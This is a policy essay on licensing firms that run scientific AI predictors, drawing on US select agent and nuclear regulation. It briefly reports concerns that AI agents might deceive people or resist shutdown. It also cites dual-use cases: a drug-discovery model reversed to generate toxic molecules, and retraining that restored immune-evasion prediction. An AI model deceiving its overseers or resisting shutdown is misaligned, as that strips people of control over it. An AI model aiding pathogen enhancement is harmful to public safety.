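# Licensing companies to run powerful scientific AI: what the select agent and nuclear regimes show

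## What would be licensed and what a license requires

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer scientific questions or predict the results of experiments well enough to help a drug maker. The same ability could help someone make a weapon. One proposal for managing this risk is to require companies to hold a government license to run such systems. The license would carry conditions, and the government could suspend or revoke it. The conditions would come from two existing regimes in the United States: the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which oversees laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. The proposal depends on whether a company that earns money from its predictions would follow those conditions, and on whether a regulator could detect violations and act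 on them.

### Scientific predictors

A scientific predictor is an AI system that answers scientific questions or predicts experimental outcomes but takes no actions itself, such as ordering materials or operating equipment. A person reads the output and decides what to do with it. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and carries out steps toward a goal.

One example, which is still only a design, is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which they feared might deceive people or resist shutdown in pursuit of their goals. The design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account explicitly for uncertainty. In research, the system would hold several competing theories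 at once, each with a probability, and would propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would start again, without the AI needing goals of its own.

A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a more exact version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A user submits a statement y and a context x, and the predictor returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. This number approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability a consistent reasoner would assign to y after updating some prior beliefs on the dataset. The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. Under these and other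 assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among candidates that score about equally well in training, and C is the factor by which training might raise that share. The paper argues that both are likely to be small. It gives requirements for preparing the data but no finished algorithm. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems, Bengio said that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions.

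Specialized biological models, the other example, already exist and are trained on protein or genome sequences. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), they can predict molecular properties, evaluate mutations and in some cases generate new sequences. During the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic, researchers used them to predict viral fitness and immune escape (a variant's ability to get past existing immunity) and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *ViroGym* (2026), a set of benchmarks for models of viral proteins, tests how well they predict the effects of individual mutations, the differences between strains that matter to the immune system, and the mutations that appear in natural viral evolution. The practical aim is to anticipate emerging strains so that vaccine makers, who need months to design, test and manufacture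 a product, can start before the World Health Organization announces which strains to target.

### Why an honest system is still open to misuse

A predictor without goals will not scheme against its users, but its answers are as useful to a malicious user as to any other. A correct estimate that a certain change would help a virus evade a vaccine could warn the vaccine's designer, but it could also help someone trying to defeat the vaccine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise says that a system able to identify a harmful disease mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a generative model built for drug discovery and reversed its objective so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours, the model had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

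Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, acknowledge the gap. In 2025 they wrote that a question-answering system still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and that preventing misuse would take further measures, including legal and regulatory ones. They also described how a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal and telling it what happened after each step. Their formal safety case excludes misuse by people who deliberately deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, likewise states that the argument "does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse".

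The design already includes a guardrail that estimates how much more likely harm would be if the system answered than if it did not, and withholds the answer when the difference passes a set threshold. This would presumably stop some dangerous requests. But the harm from an answer depends on who is asking, and a user with bad intentions can present himself as a vaccine researcher. The safety case also does not cover queries crafted to fool the system. Finally, the company has to set the threshold and leave it in place even when refusals are driving customers away, and no proof about the predictor covers the company's incentives.

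Another remedy is to keep dangerous data out of a model's training set. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that some developers have tried this, and recommends a common process for deciding which data to restrict, so that developers no longer decide alone. The results so far are mixed. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all domains of life, left out viruses known to infect people. Other researchers then trained it further on data from such viruses and, as Chan and colleagues report, recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity. More basically, a model trained without data on human viruses is of little use to people who make vaccines against them. When a model is useful because of its hazardous knowledge, the remaining option is to control who uses it and how.

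How much harm such systems would add is uncertain. Chan and colleagues describe two studies of novices. In a randomized study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-only tasks as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested general-purpose language models, so they bear only indirectly on specialized predictors used by trained biologists, who can ask better questions and judge the answers. No published study has shown a new human pathogen taken from AI design through laboratory validation. The case for a license rests on a plausible and growing hazard rather than a past disaster.

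### A company that sells predictions

A hypothetical company sells predictions of how genetic changes alter a pathogen's behavior. A customer describes a change, and a model running on the company's own computers returns an estimate of the effect and a measure of confidence. Vaccine makers use the service to decide which variants to prepare for, and health agencies use it to judge whether a newly detected variant deserves attention. A person who wanted a more harmful pathogen could ask similar questions. The company earns more when it has more customers and refuses fewer requests, and every identity check adds to its costs.

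*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for safety standards, illustrates one of its risk levels with an assistant much like this company's product. The assistant can help generate new vaccines but, without significant safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape the immunity that vaccines give. The proposal classes it as having some severe risks and some safe uses, and would allow it only with strong safeguards. These might include identity checks on customers, limits on further training, bans on certain applications and close monitoring after release.

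The example makes licensing look easier than it would be for much of the field, because a single identifiable company holds the model. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. A license can bind a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, but it gives regulators far less control over a model that anyone can download.

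### Registration, audit, approval and license

Proposals for regulating AI often lump several instruments together. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate regimes, and the separation matters for the prediction company.

Registration in its simplest form means that a company tells the government who it is and what it runs. The government does not judge whether the company is fit to operate. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) also "registers" laboratories, but its registration amounts to a license because it is illegal to hold the listed pathogens without it.

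An audit compares what the company does with some standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as AI systems' capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their life. If an auditor discovers that the prediction company has stopped checking its customers' identities, whether anything happens depends on who receives the report and what powers they have.

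Approval applies to a product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation" as government certification that legally clears a product for development, production and marketing, and *Certified Safe* (2024) develops such a scheme for the most capable general-purpose models. The Federal Aviation Administration's type certification approves an aircraft's design, while its production certification permits a manufacturer to build duplicates of that design. Approving the prediction company's model would resemble type certification. A regulator would examine one version before release and decide whether it was safe enough to sell.

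A license here attaches to the operator and lasts as long as it operates. This seems to suit a scientific predictor better than approval before release, because so much of the danger lies outside the model. The same version could be fairly safe at a company that knows its customers and keeps records of their queries, and dangerous at one that sells to anybody. Examining the model before release would reveal little of this. But a regulator that looked only at the operator would miss it when a new version was much more capable than the old one, so a workable license would probably have to include approval of major changes to the model, along with registration and audits. Approval and licensing also overlap in practice. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* lists the NRC among its models for approval, although the NRC also supervises plant operators for years after a reactor starts.

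Licensing is also the hardest of these instruments to set up. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or for evaluation before release, which could take months or years to establish. Licensing could also burden smaller developers and concentrate the market. The brief adds that many of these concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing.

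### The conditions under study

For the prediction company, the most important day-to-day condition would be managed access, which means offering the model only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, at a level suited to the risk. The conditions borrowed from the two regimes are registration, personnel reliability checks, inspection, revocation and financial responsibility. They are largely ways to make sure the company keeps managing access this way when nobody is watching.

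Registration would identify the licensee (the company that holds the license and is responsible for meeting its conditions), the models it runs and the places where it runs them. Personnel reliability checks would cover employees who could copy the model, switch off a filter or admit a customer without asking the usual questions. These checks assess whether the regulator and employer can trust a person with hazardous material or controls, both at the start and continually afterward. They matter because, as Chan and colleagues point out, insiders can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring, which weakens the safeguards built into the model.

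Inspection would let government staff read the company's records, question employees and test whether the safeguards work. The NRC even stations resident inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. If someone stole a copy of the prediction company's model, nothing would be missing, a problem that nuclear and pathogen inspectors face less often. The inspector would therefore depend heavily on computer logs, which the company itself keeps.

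The threat of revocation gives companies a reason to meet the other license conditions, since a company with one product loses all its income when the government withdraws permission to sell it. But revocation also cuts off customers, and if vaccine makers have come to rely on the predictions, a regulator may hesitate to revoke the license during an outbreak. A company that expects this has less reason to comply.

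Financial responsibility is a duty to hold insurance or other funds to pay for harm done to others. Without it, a small company can lose at most what it owns, even though an outbreak it causes could cost the public many times that amount. Nuclear operators deal with part of this problem through retrospective premiums, which every member of an insurance pool owes only after a member has an accident.

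None of these conditions is reliable on its own. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, which recommends layers of safeguards for automated research, points out that people can get around access controls, automated filters make errors, and human review may become perfunctory. A license would make one company answerable for these weaknesses but would not remove them.

### What the evidence can establish

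No AI operator yet holds a license of this kind, so there is only indirect evidence about whether such companies would comply. Some of that evidence is much more relevant than the rest.

Legal texts set out what a licensee must do and what a regulator may do in response, but not how often licensees comply or regulators act. Economic theory helps identify when a company gains by complying, for instance when detection is likely and penalties are large compared with the savings from cheating. Its conclusions depend on quantities that no one has measured for AI companies.

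Experiments provide firmer evidence about cause and effect, because researchers who assign inspectors or auditors at random can separate the effect of an inspection from the kind of firm that receives it. But a result about inspectors in another industry may not apply to a company whose hazard is information. Technical tests of license triggers, the rules that decide which systems need a license, can show how well a rule sorts existing models, but not how developers would redesign their models to avoid needing a license.

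The inspection records of nuclear plants and select agent laboratories cover decades of conduct by real licensees under legal pressure. But a low count of violations may reflect good conduct or poor inspection, and severe accidents are so rare that a long run without one is weak evidence of safety. Case reports of licenses that failed or lapsed can show how a system breaks down, sometimes in great detail. They are little help in estimating how often breakdowns occur, because investigators write far more about failures than about uneventful years.

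Voluntary trials at AI companies, in which outside evaluators examine models or companies vet their users, are the closest match in subject matter. They can show that a practice is technically possible and roughly what it costs. But these companies chose to take part and could usually set the terms or withdraw, whereas a license matters most for a company that would rather avoid both the checks and the reporting.

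## The select agent rules

Laboratories in the Federal Select Agent Program pose the same basic problem as the prediction company, because their work can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. According to the program's fact sheet *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025), it covers 63 agents and toxins, and 230 institutions held registrations in 2024. Only 17% were commercial and most of the others were universities and government laboratories, so regulators have had limited practice applying these rules to businesses.

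Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees agents that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), oversees those that threaten animals and plants. The HHS regulations are in *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), current to August 18, 2026. The USDA has parallel rules.

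### How the law grew

In 1995, a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria by lying about why he wanted them. He was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress was concerned that people could obtain such organisms legally and easily, and in 1996 it told HHS to list dangerous agents, register the institutions that shipped or received them, and set safety rules for transfers. The law required little of laboratories that kept a listed pathogen but never sent it anywhere.

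After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress barred certain "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. According to a later House report, a 2002 amendment made it a crime for anyone to possess a select agent without registration. The main statute of 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, extended regulation beyond transfers to possession and use. It also gave the USDA its part of the program.

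The last large change came in 2012, when regulators created a stricter class called Tier 1. It covers the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola virus. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that five agents would be removed from the full select agent list in January 2025. Three of them are species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that mainly infects livestock.

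An AI law that applied only to the sale or release of models would leave a gap similar to the 1996 gap, because it would not cover a company that kept a dangerous model on its own servers and sold the model's answers.

### Registering agents and places

A laboratory must first find out whether it holds anything on the list. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which contains the 2002 statute for human pathogens, HHS must consider several factors when deciding whether to list an agent, including its effect on health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. HHS must review the list at least every two years. Congress added another factor for the agricultural list in 2018. According to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), the USDA must also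 consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease more than the risk justifies.

The rules exempt some material. A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. HHS can also exclude a weakened strain if someone applies with supporting evidence. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's specimen can usually avoid registration by reporting it and then destroying the agent or sending it to a registered laboratory within seven days.

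Everyone else needs a certificate of registration before possessing, using or transferring a select agent. The certificate covers one physical location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings, and names the agents and activities the government permits there. It lasts at most three years. The laboratory must apply for an amendment and have it approved before adding an agent, changing an activity or replacing key staff. It must also follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, even one it does not currently have.

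HHS can waive requirements for an institution that is helping to respond to a public health emergency, but only for 30 days, and it can extend the waiver only once, for another 30. A similar clause in an AI license would give a regulator some flexibility if vaccine makers needed predictions during an outbreak. It would also relax the safeguards when demand for predictions was probably highest.

Each laboratory must name a responsible official with the authority to make it comply. The official must have a physical presence at the site, and the regulations expressly rule out a presence only by telephone or video. If the official leaves, the laboratory must notify the government immediately and can keep working with its agents only if it appoints a government-approved replacement. The official must also give staff the contact details for government hotlines where they can report concerns anonymously.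 The equivalent at an AI company would be a named executive who could overrule the sales department.

### Checking people

The government screens the institution, its responsible official and anyone who owns or controls it. For a company, control means owning at least half of it or managing its work with select agents or the people who have access to them. An investor with 49% and no such role would not be screened. Government agencies and accredited public universities are exempt from the institutional check, but their individual staff must still be screened.

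Before anyone gets access, the FBI carries out a security risk assessment. The laboratory decides who has a legitimate need and submits their names. The FBI then searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases for legal grounds to refuse them. HHS or the USDA makes the final decision, and an approval lasts at most three years.

The government must refuse a restricted person. The criminal part of the U.S. Code defines this as anyone who:

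- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice or an unlawful user of controlled substances
- is in the United States illegally
- has been in a mental institution by commitment or, in the statute's words, "adjudicated as a mental defective"
- is a national of a country that the US has designated as a supporter of international terrorism, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident, or acts for such a country
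- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization.

The government may, but need not, refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorism-related crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power. It may also refuse anyone when necessary to protect public health and safety. A person who is refused can appeal within 180 days, but the government can rely on secret evidence in the review if disclosing it would endanger national security or an investigation.

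The rules define access to include the ability to gain possession of an agent, so someone who can open the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Acceptable Conditions for Allowing a “Restricted Person” Access* (2017) allows a restricted person into a registered room only if the laboratory has secured the agents beforehand and an approved employee escorts the person throughout.

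A database search finds only what someone has already recorded, so it would not reveal a new grievance or a recent offer of money. The rules for Tier 1 agents go further by requiring laboratories to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterward. Staff must report incidents or conditions that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Laboratories must train them to do this and brief them every year on how to recognize insider threats.

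The laboratory, not the FBI, carries out the suitability assessment. The regulations require procedures but don't specify which questions to ask or which answers would disqualify someone. Leaving the assessment to the laboratory makes some sense, since colleagues see more of a person than the government does. But a laboratory also has reasons to overlook problems in a scientist it needs, as a prediction company would with an engineer who was hard to replace.

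### Plans, restricted experiments and inspections

The laboratory needs a written security plan based on the risks at its site. The basic measures include locked storage, escorts for unapproved visitors and a ban on sharing keycards or passwords. A laboratory can use other measures if they provide at least equal security. For Tier 1 agents, it must have at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. The rules for smallpox are stricter still and require a Top Secret clearance for anyone with unescorted access.

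A separate incident response plan must cover theft, loss, release, inventory discrepancies, security breaches (including breaches of information systems), fires and natural disasters. The laboratory must review both plans every year and test them with drills or exercises. If an agent is stolen or lost, the laboratory must tell the regulator and law enforcement immediately, even if it has since recovered the material.

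Some experiments need separate approval from HHS. The regulations list three kinds:

1. giving a select agent resistance to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise control of the disease
2. making DNA that contains the genes for certain extremely lethal toxins
3. combining SARS-CoV, the virus behind the 2003 outbreak, with SARS-CoV-2 in a way that transfers genes for virulence.

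To run a restricted experiment, a laboratory must submit a written request with scientific support. It also needs approval to possess the experiment's products. This is the part of the regime most like a rule on particular uses of an AI system. A regulator could, for example, require a prediction company to get approval before answering certain kinds of question. But the existing rule covers only laboratory work, so it does not require approval for using a computer to predict the result of a restricted experiment.

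HHS can inspect a laboratory without notice and copy its records. It may also inspect before issuing a certificate and make approval depend on the result. Certificates last at most three years, so HHS has another opportunity to inspect at renewal, when the laboratory must resubmit its current plans. But the regulations do not require a government inspection at either point or set a minimum frequency for later ones. The only annual inspections they require are the laboratory's own, which the responsible official must arrange for each registered space. Finding out how often government inspectors visit in practice would require checking the inspection record. An AI law that copied this wording would give the regulator strong inspection powers without requiring it to use them.

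The public learns little about individual laboratories. The 2002 statute exempts site-specific registration data and reports of theft, loss or release from freedom of information requests. It also allows agencies to withhold identifying details from inspection reports when disclosure would endanger public health or safety. This protects laboratories from thieves, but outsiders can rarely check whether the regulator is doing its job.

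### Losing a registration, and other penalties

HHS may deny, suspend or revoke a registration on four grounds. The first is that the institution, its responsible official or its owner falls within a restricted category. The second is that the authorities reasonably suspect one of them of the terrorism or foreign-agent links described above. The third is failure to meet any requirement of the regulations. The fourth is that the action is necessary to protect public health and safety, even if there has been no violation.

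These broad powers take effect quickly. A laboratory that loses its registration must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them. It has 30 days to appeal, but a revocation stays in force until the agency reaches a final decision. The USDA rule for plant pathogens, the eCFR's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, applies this to suspensions too, but the HHS rule has no such wording. If an AI license worked this way, a company that lost its license could not keep selling predictions while it appealed.

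A laboratory can also give up its registration voluntarily, but only once it no longer possesses or uses any select agent.

The 2002 statute set maximum civil penalties of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. The eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists the inflation-adjusted maximums as $435,272 and $870,549. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) applies these amounts to penalties assessed since January 28, 2026, for violations since November 2015. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the limits as applying to each violation, so the total for a case with several violations could be higher. It lists knowingly providing false information and repeatedly failing to fix problems as examples of what can lead to a referral for civil penalties.

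Fines of this size might worry a university laboratory. They would matter much less to a company running the kind of predictor that Bengio said would cost billions of dollars to train, because the maximum for one violation is less than $1 million. Losing its license would be a much more serious penalty for that company.

The criminal penalties are heavier. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to 10 years in prison. Anyone else who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years. The same maximum applies to anyone who transfers one to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. Unauthorized possession of smallpox virus carries at least 25 years. These crimes concern who holds or receives the material. A registered laboratory that neglects its training or drills mainly risks civil penalties and the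 loss of its registration. Lawmakers who borrowed this structure for AI would have to decide whether to criminalize only running a model without a license, or also a licensee's knowing failure to keep checking its customers.

They would also have to draft the crime carefully. Under a 2004 amendment, the criminal statute identified select agents by citing sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the regulations. But the regulations that took effect in 2005 put the main HHS list, including Ebola virus and ricin, in section 73.3. This left room to argue that the crime did not cover those agents, and Congress did not correct the citation until 2019.

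### When the hazard is a file

Regulators wrote the select agent rules for physical samples, which a laboratory can count, lock up and destroy. But a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original.

The difference is limited because pathogens also multiply. Someone could take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more, and no vial would be missing. The record-keeping rules seem to reflect this. For toxins, which do not reproduce, a laboratory must record the current quantity, such as the number of milligrams. For living agents in long-term storage, it must record details such as what it acquired, where it is kept and who has moved it. Counting therefore protects pathogens only partly, and much depends on the people with access. A stolen model is still easier to exploit, because a thief needs computers but no laboratory or skill in growing pathogens.

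Laboratories also lose track of samples. APHIS says that since 2003 the program has received at least 100 reports from institutions that "discovered" agents they were not registered to hold. Many of the agents had belonged to researchers who had since left, and some had obsolete names. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, in September 2026 the CDC proposed a dedicated form for reporting such discoveries. An AI company could likewise lose track of an old backup or a copy on a former employee's laptop, and it would have no physical sample to search for.

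The duties that concern people would apply to AI companies with few changes. A company could appoint a responsible official, submit its staff for security risk assessments, monitor their suitability and report thefts. The definition of access would also work well, since an engineer who could download the model would need approval even if he had never done so. Regulators could still inspect without notice and require prior approval of changes.

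The duties tied to a place would need rewriting. A certificate for one location does not fit a model that runs in several data centers, and a 15-minute police response would not stop someone from copying the model over the internet. The existing rules require information security, but mainly for the systems that control doors and hold records about the agents. For AI, the model itself would need that protection. The transfer rule would work between companies, because the government could approve each transfer to another licensee. It would rule out releasing a model for anyone to download, since every recipient would need a license.

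Disposal is harder to verify for an AI model than for a pathogen. A laboratory that inactivates a pathogen for further use must normally use a procedure it has validated and test that nothing viable remains. A company that deletes a model can show that the known copies are gone, but no test can rule out an unknown one. Revoking the company's license would still end its legal sales, but the hazard might remain if a copy survived.

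The largest gap is that similar rules for AI would not cover customers who buy predictions. The select agent rules control who can obtain the material, but nothing in the HHS regulations limits what a laboratory may publish or tell others about its results. A customer who buys a prediction never possesses the model, so they would not have "access" to it under the current definition, even though the prediction may be exactly what a weapon maker needs. The closest existing provision applies to small amounts of toxin, which are exempt from registration on the condition that anyone who transfers them identifies the recipient, documents a legitimate need and reports suspicious activity. For a company that sells predictions, a similar duty would have to apply to every customer whose questions could be dangerous.

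## The nuclear licensing rules

The select agent rules mainly control who can hold something dangerous. The rules for nuclear power plants also govern how a company runs its plant from day to day. They require a license for the plant and another for each person who works the reactor's controls. Most plants belong to companies that sell electricity, which resemble the prediction company more closely than universities and government laboratories do.

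### Permission to build and to operate

Before 1954, nuclear technology in the United States was a military monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened it to companies under federal licenses. The Atomic Energy Commission both issued the licenses and promoted the industry. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) describes how these two jobs conflicted in 1956. The commission's chairman agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, while his agency was still reviewing it. The commission then granted the construction permit, although its expert advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. After the plant reached full power, a cooling problem melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped. In 1974, Congress split the agency and gave its regulatory work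 to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A department that both promoted and licensed AI would face a similar conflict.

The older licensing route, in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, has two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis, and later for an operating license, submitting a final safety analysis report. The final report describes the plant, its operating limits and what would happen if equipment failed. It must cover the design-basis accidents, which Guerra and Khlaaf, in a study for the AI Now Institute, define as accidents that the plant must withstand without harming people or the environment.

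When the construction permit and operating license are separate, a company builds the plant before knowing whether it may run it. The second reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania received its construction permit in 1974 and its operating license in 1987. The combined license, in Part 52 of the NRC's rules, grants both permissions before construction. It lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC checks the results before the company can load fuel. An applicant can save more time by using a design the NRC has already certified.

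An operating license lasts up to 40 years and is renewable, while a select agent registration lasts at most three. The company cannot transfer its operating license without the NRC's consent. The license contains technical specifications, which set operating limits and list equipment that must be working. If the plant no longer meets one of these conditions, the company must shut down the reactor or take the remedial steps the specifications allow, without waiting for an order. The company must also carry accident insurance and accept resident inspectors.

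### Changes the company can approve itself

Over 40 years, a plant replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and upgrades instruments. The NRC could not review every such change in advance, so it lets the company make many of them alone. The rule is section 50.59 of the regulations, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. A company needs a license amendment first if a change would alter the technical specifications. It also needs one if the change would:

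- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the safety analysis covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
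- depart from the evaluation method behind the safety analysis.

The licensee itself decides whether a change needs approval, according to an NRC staff paper (NRC 1997). It must write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. The NRC might therefore first read about a change two years after the company made it. The company also has a reason to decide that no approval is needed, because an amendment takes time and money. In the 1990s, the Millstone plant in Connecticut became a national controversy partly because its refueling procedures did not match its license.

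When a change needs a license amendment, the NRC must notify the public, and people whose interests the amendment may affect can request a hearing. An amendment can take effect before the hearing if it involves no "significant hazards consideration". The NRC informed plant owners of the first formal criteria for deciding this in *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983).

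### Licensing and watching people

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing reactor operators and decide what qualifications they need. The NRC can suspend an operator's license for a violation. But Longstreth and colleagues report that the early NRC tried to regulate "power plants not people". That changed after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A 1980 law ordered the NRC to plan better training and to consider testing operators every six months, with written questions and simulated emergencies. It also ordered a study of whether to license plant managers and senior company officers.

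The current system is less demanding than some of those ideas. Under Part 55 of the regulations, a candidate must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes work on a simulator. The license covers a particular plant and lasts six years. Requalification includes an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every two years. The NRC licenses operators and the senior operators who direct them, but not the executives above them.

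A much larger group of workers needs permission to enter the sensitive parts of a plant without an escort. The company checks their identity, recent employment, credit history and reputation, and the FBI checks their fingerprints against criminal records. Workers also take a standardized psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose results raise concerns or whose jobs are especially critical. The company makes the final decision, whereas in the select agent program HHS or the USDA does. The company must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in the most sensitive jobs.

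The fitness-for-duty rules, in Part 26, require drug and alcohol tests before a worker gains access, after certain accidents and whenever someone has reason to suspect a problem. Companies also test at random, and the number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of workers in the program. Anyone who tampers with a test loses access permanently. Companies also train staff to notice and report signs that a colleague may be impaired or untrustworthy, a practice called behavioral observation. Supervisors review each person with unescorted access every year.

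Individual licenses for the employees who control the prediction company's models, filters and customer checks would give them something of their own to lose, even though the company has no control room. An engineer whose manager told him to skip a safety test could reply that he would lose his license, although he would still depend on the manager for his salary. Random drug tests seem less useful here than background checks and behavioral observation, because an engineer can usually take days over a release, while a reactor operator may have minutes to respond to an emergency.

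### Orders, fines and revocation

The NRC can order a company to change how it operates, or suspend its license and shut the plant down. The company normally has time to respond before an order takes effect. If public safety requires it or a violation was deliberate, the order can take effect immediately, and the company can then challenge it at a hearing.

Before the NRC can impose a civil penalty, the U.S. Code requires it to notify the company and give it a chance to explain why it should not be fined. If the company refuses to pay, the Attorney General can sue. The statute set a maximum of $100,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have more than tripled, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year-long violation could therefore in theory cost a company more than $100 million, though the NRC need not seek the maximum. A daily penalty would be a much stronger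 threat to an AI company than the select agent program's limit of less than $1 million per violation. Enforcement also varies over time. Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

Under the U.S. Code, the NRC's grounds for revoking a license include a material false statement in the application, a violation of the license or the regulations, and facts that would have led the NRC to refuse the license. The section "Continued Operation of Facilities" in Congress's *Public Law 703* (1954), the Atomic Energy Act, lets the government take over a plant after revoking its license if the public needs it to keep running. The government must pay compensation for using the plant. A similar power over AI would make it easier to revoke the prediction company's license during an outbreak, though the government would probably still need the company's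 engineers to run the model.

Besides the company, anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect can ask to take part in a hearing, and people who live near a plant often qualify. The select agent rules give outsiders no such way to challenge the regulator. This right would be hard to copy for AI, because the possible victims of a pathogen would not be limited to people near the company's computers. The test for who can take part might be so narrow that only the company and its competitors qualify, or so broad that anybody could delay a license.

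### The rules are changing

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that the NRC would have to decide on reactor licenses within 18 months. The order also called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing and less burdensome oversight of operating plants.

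The NRC has completed several of the new rules. Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for all types of reactor, became final in March 2026, although Congress had asked for a new route years before the order. Part 53 relies much more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). New hearing procedures apply to cases the NRC announces from December 3, 2026. The NRC expects to finish the simplest hearings in less than six months and the more complex ones in about 11 to 13.5 months (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). These schedules do not cover enforcement cases.

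In October 2026, the NRC also finalized a rule for reactors that the Energy or Defense departments have already authorized. A company can use evidence from those departments to support a commercial application, but it must still meet the NRC's requirements and account for any differences in design, site or hazards. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported that the accompanying guidance took effect on November 23, while the NRC was publishing the rule separately.

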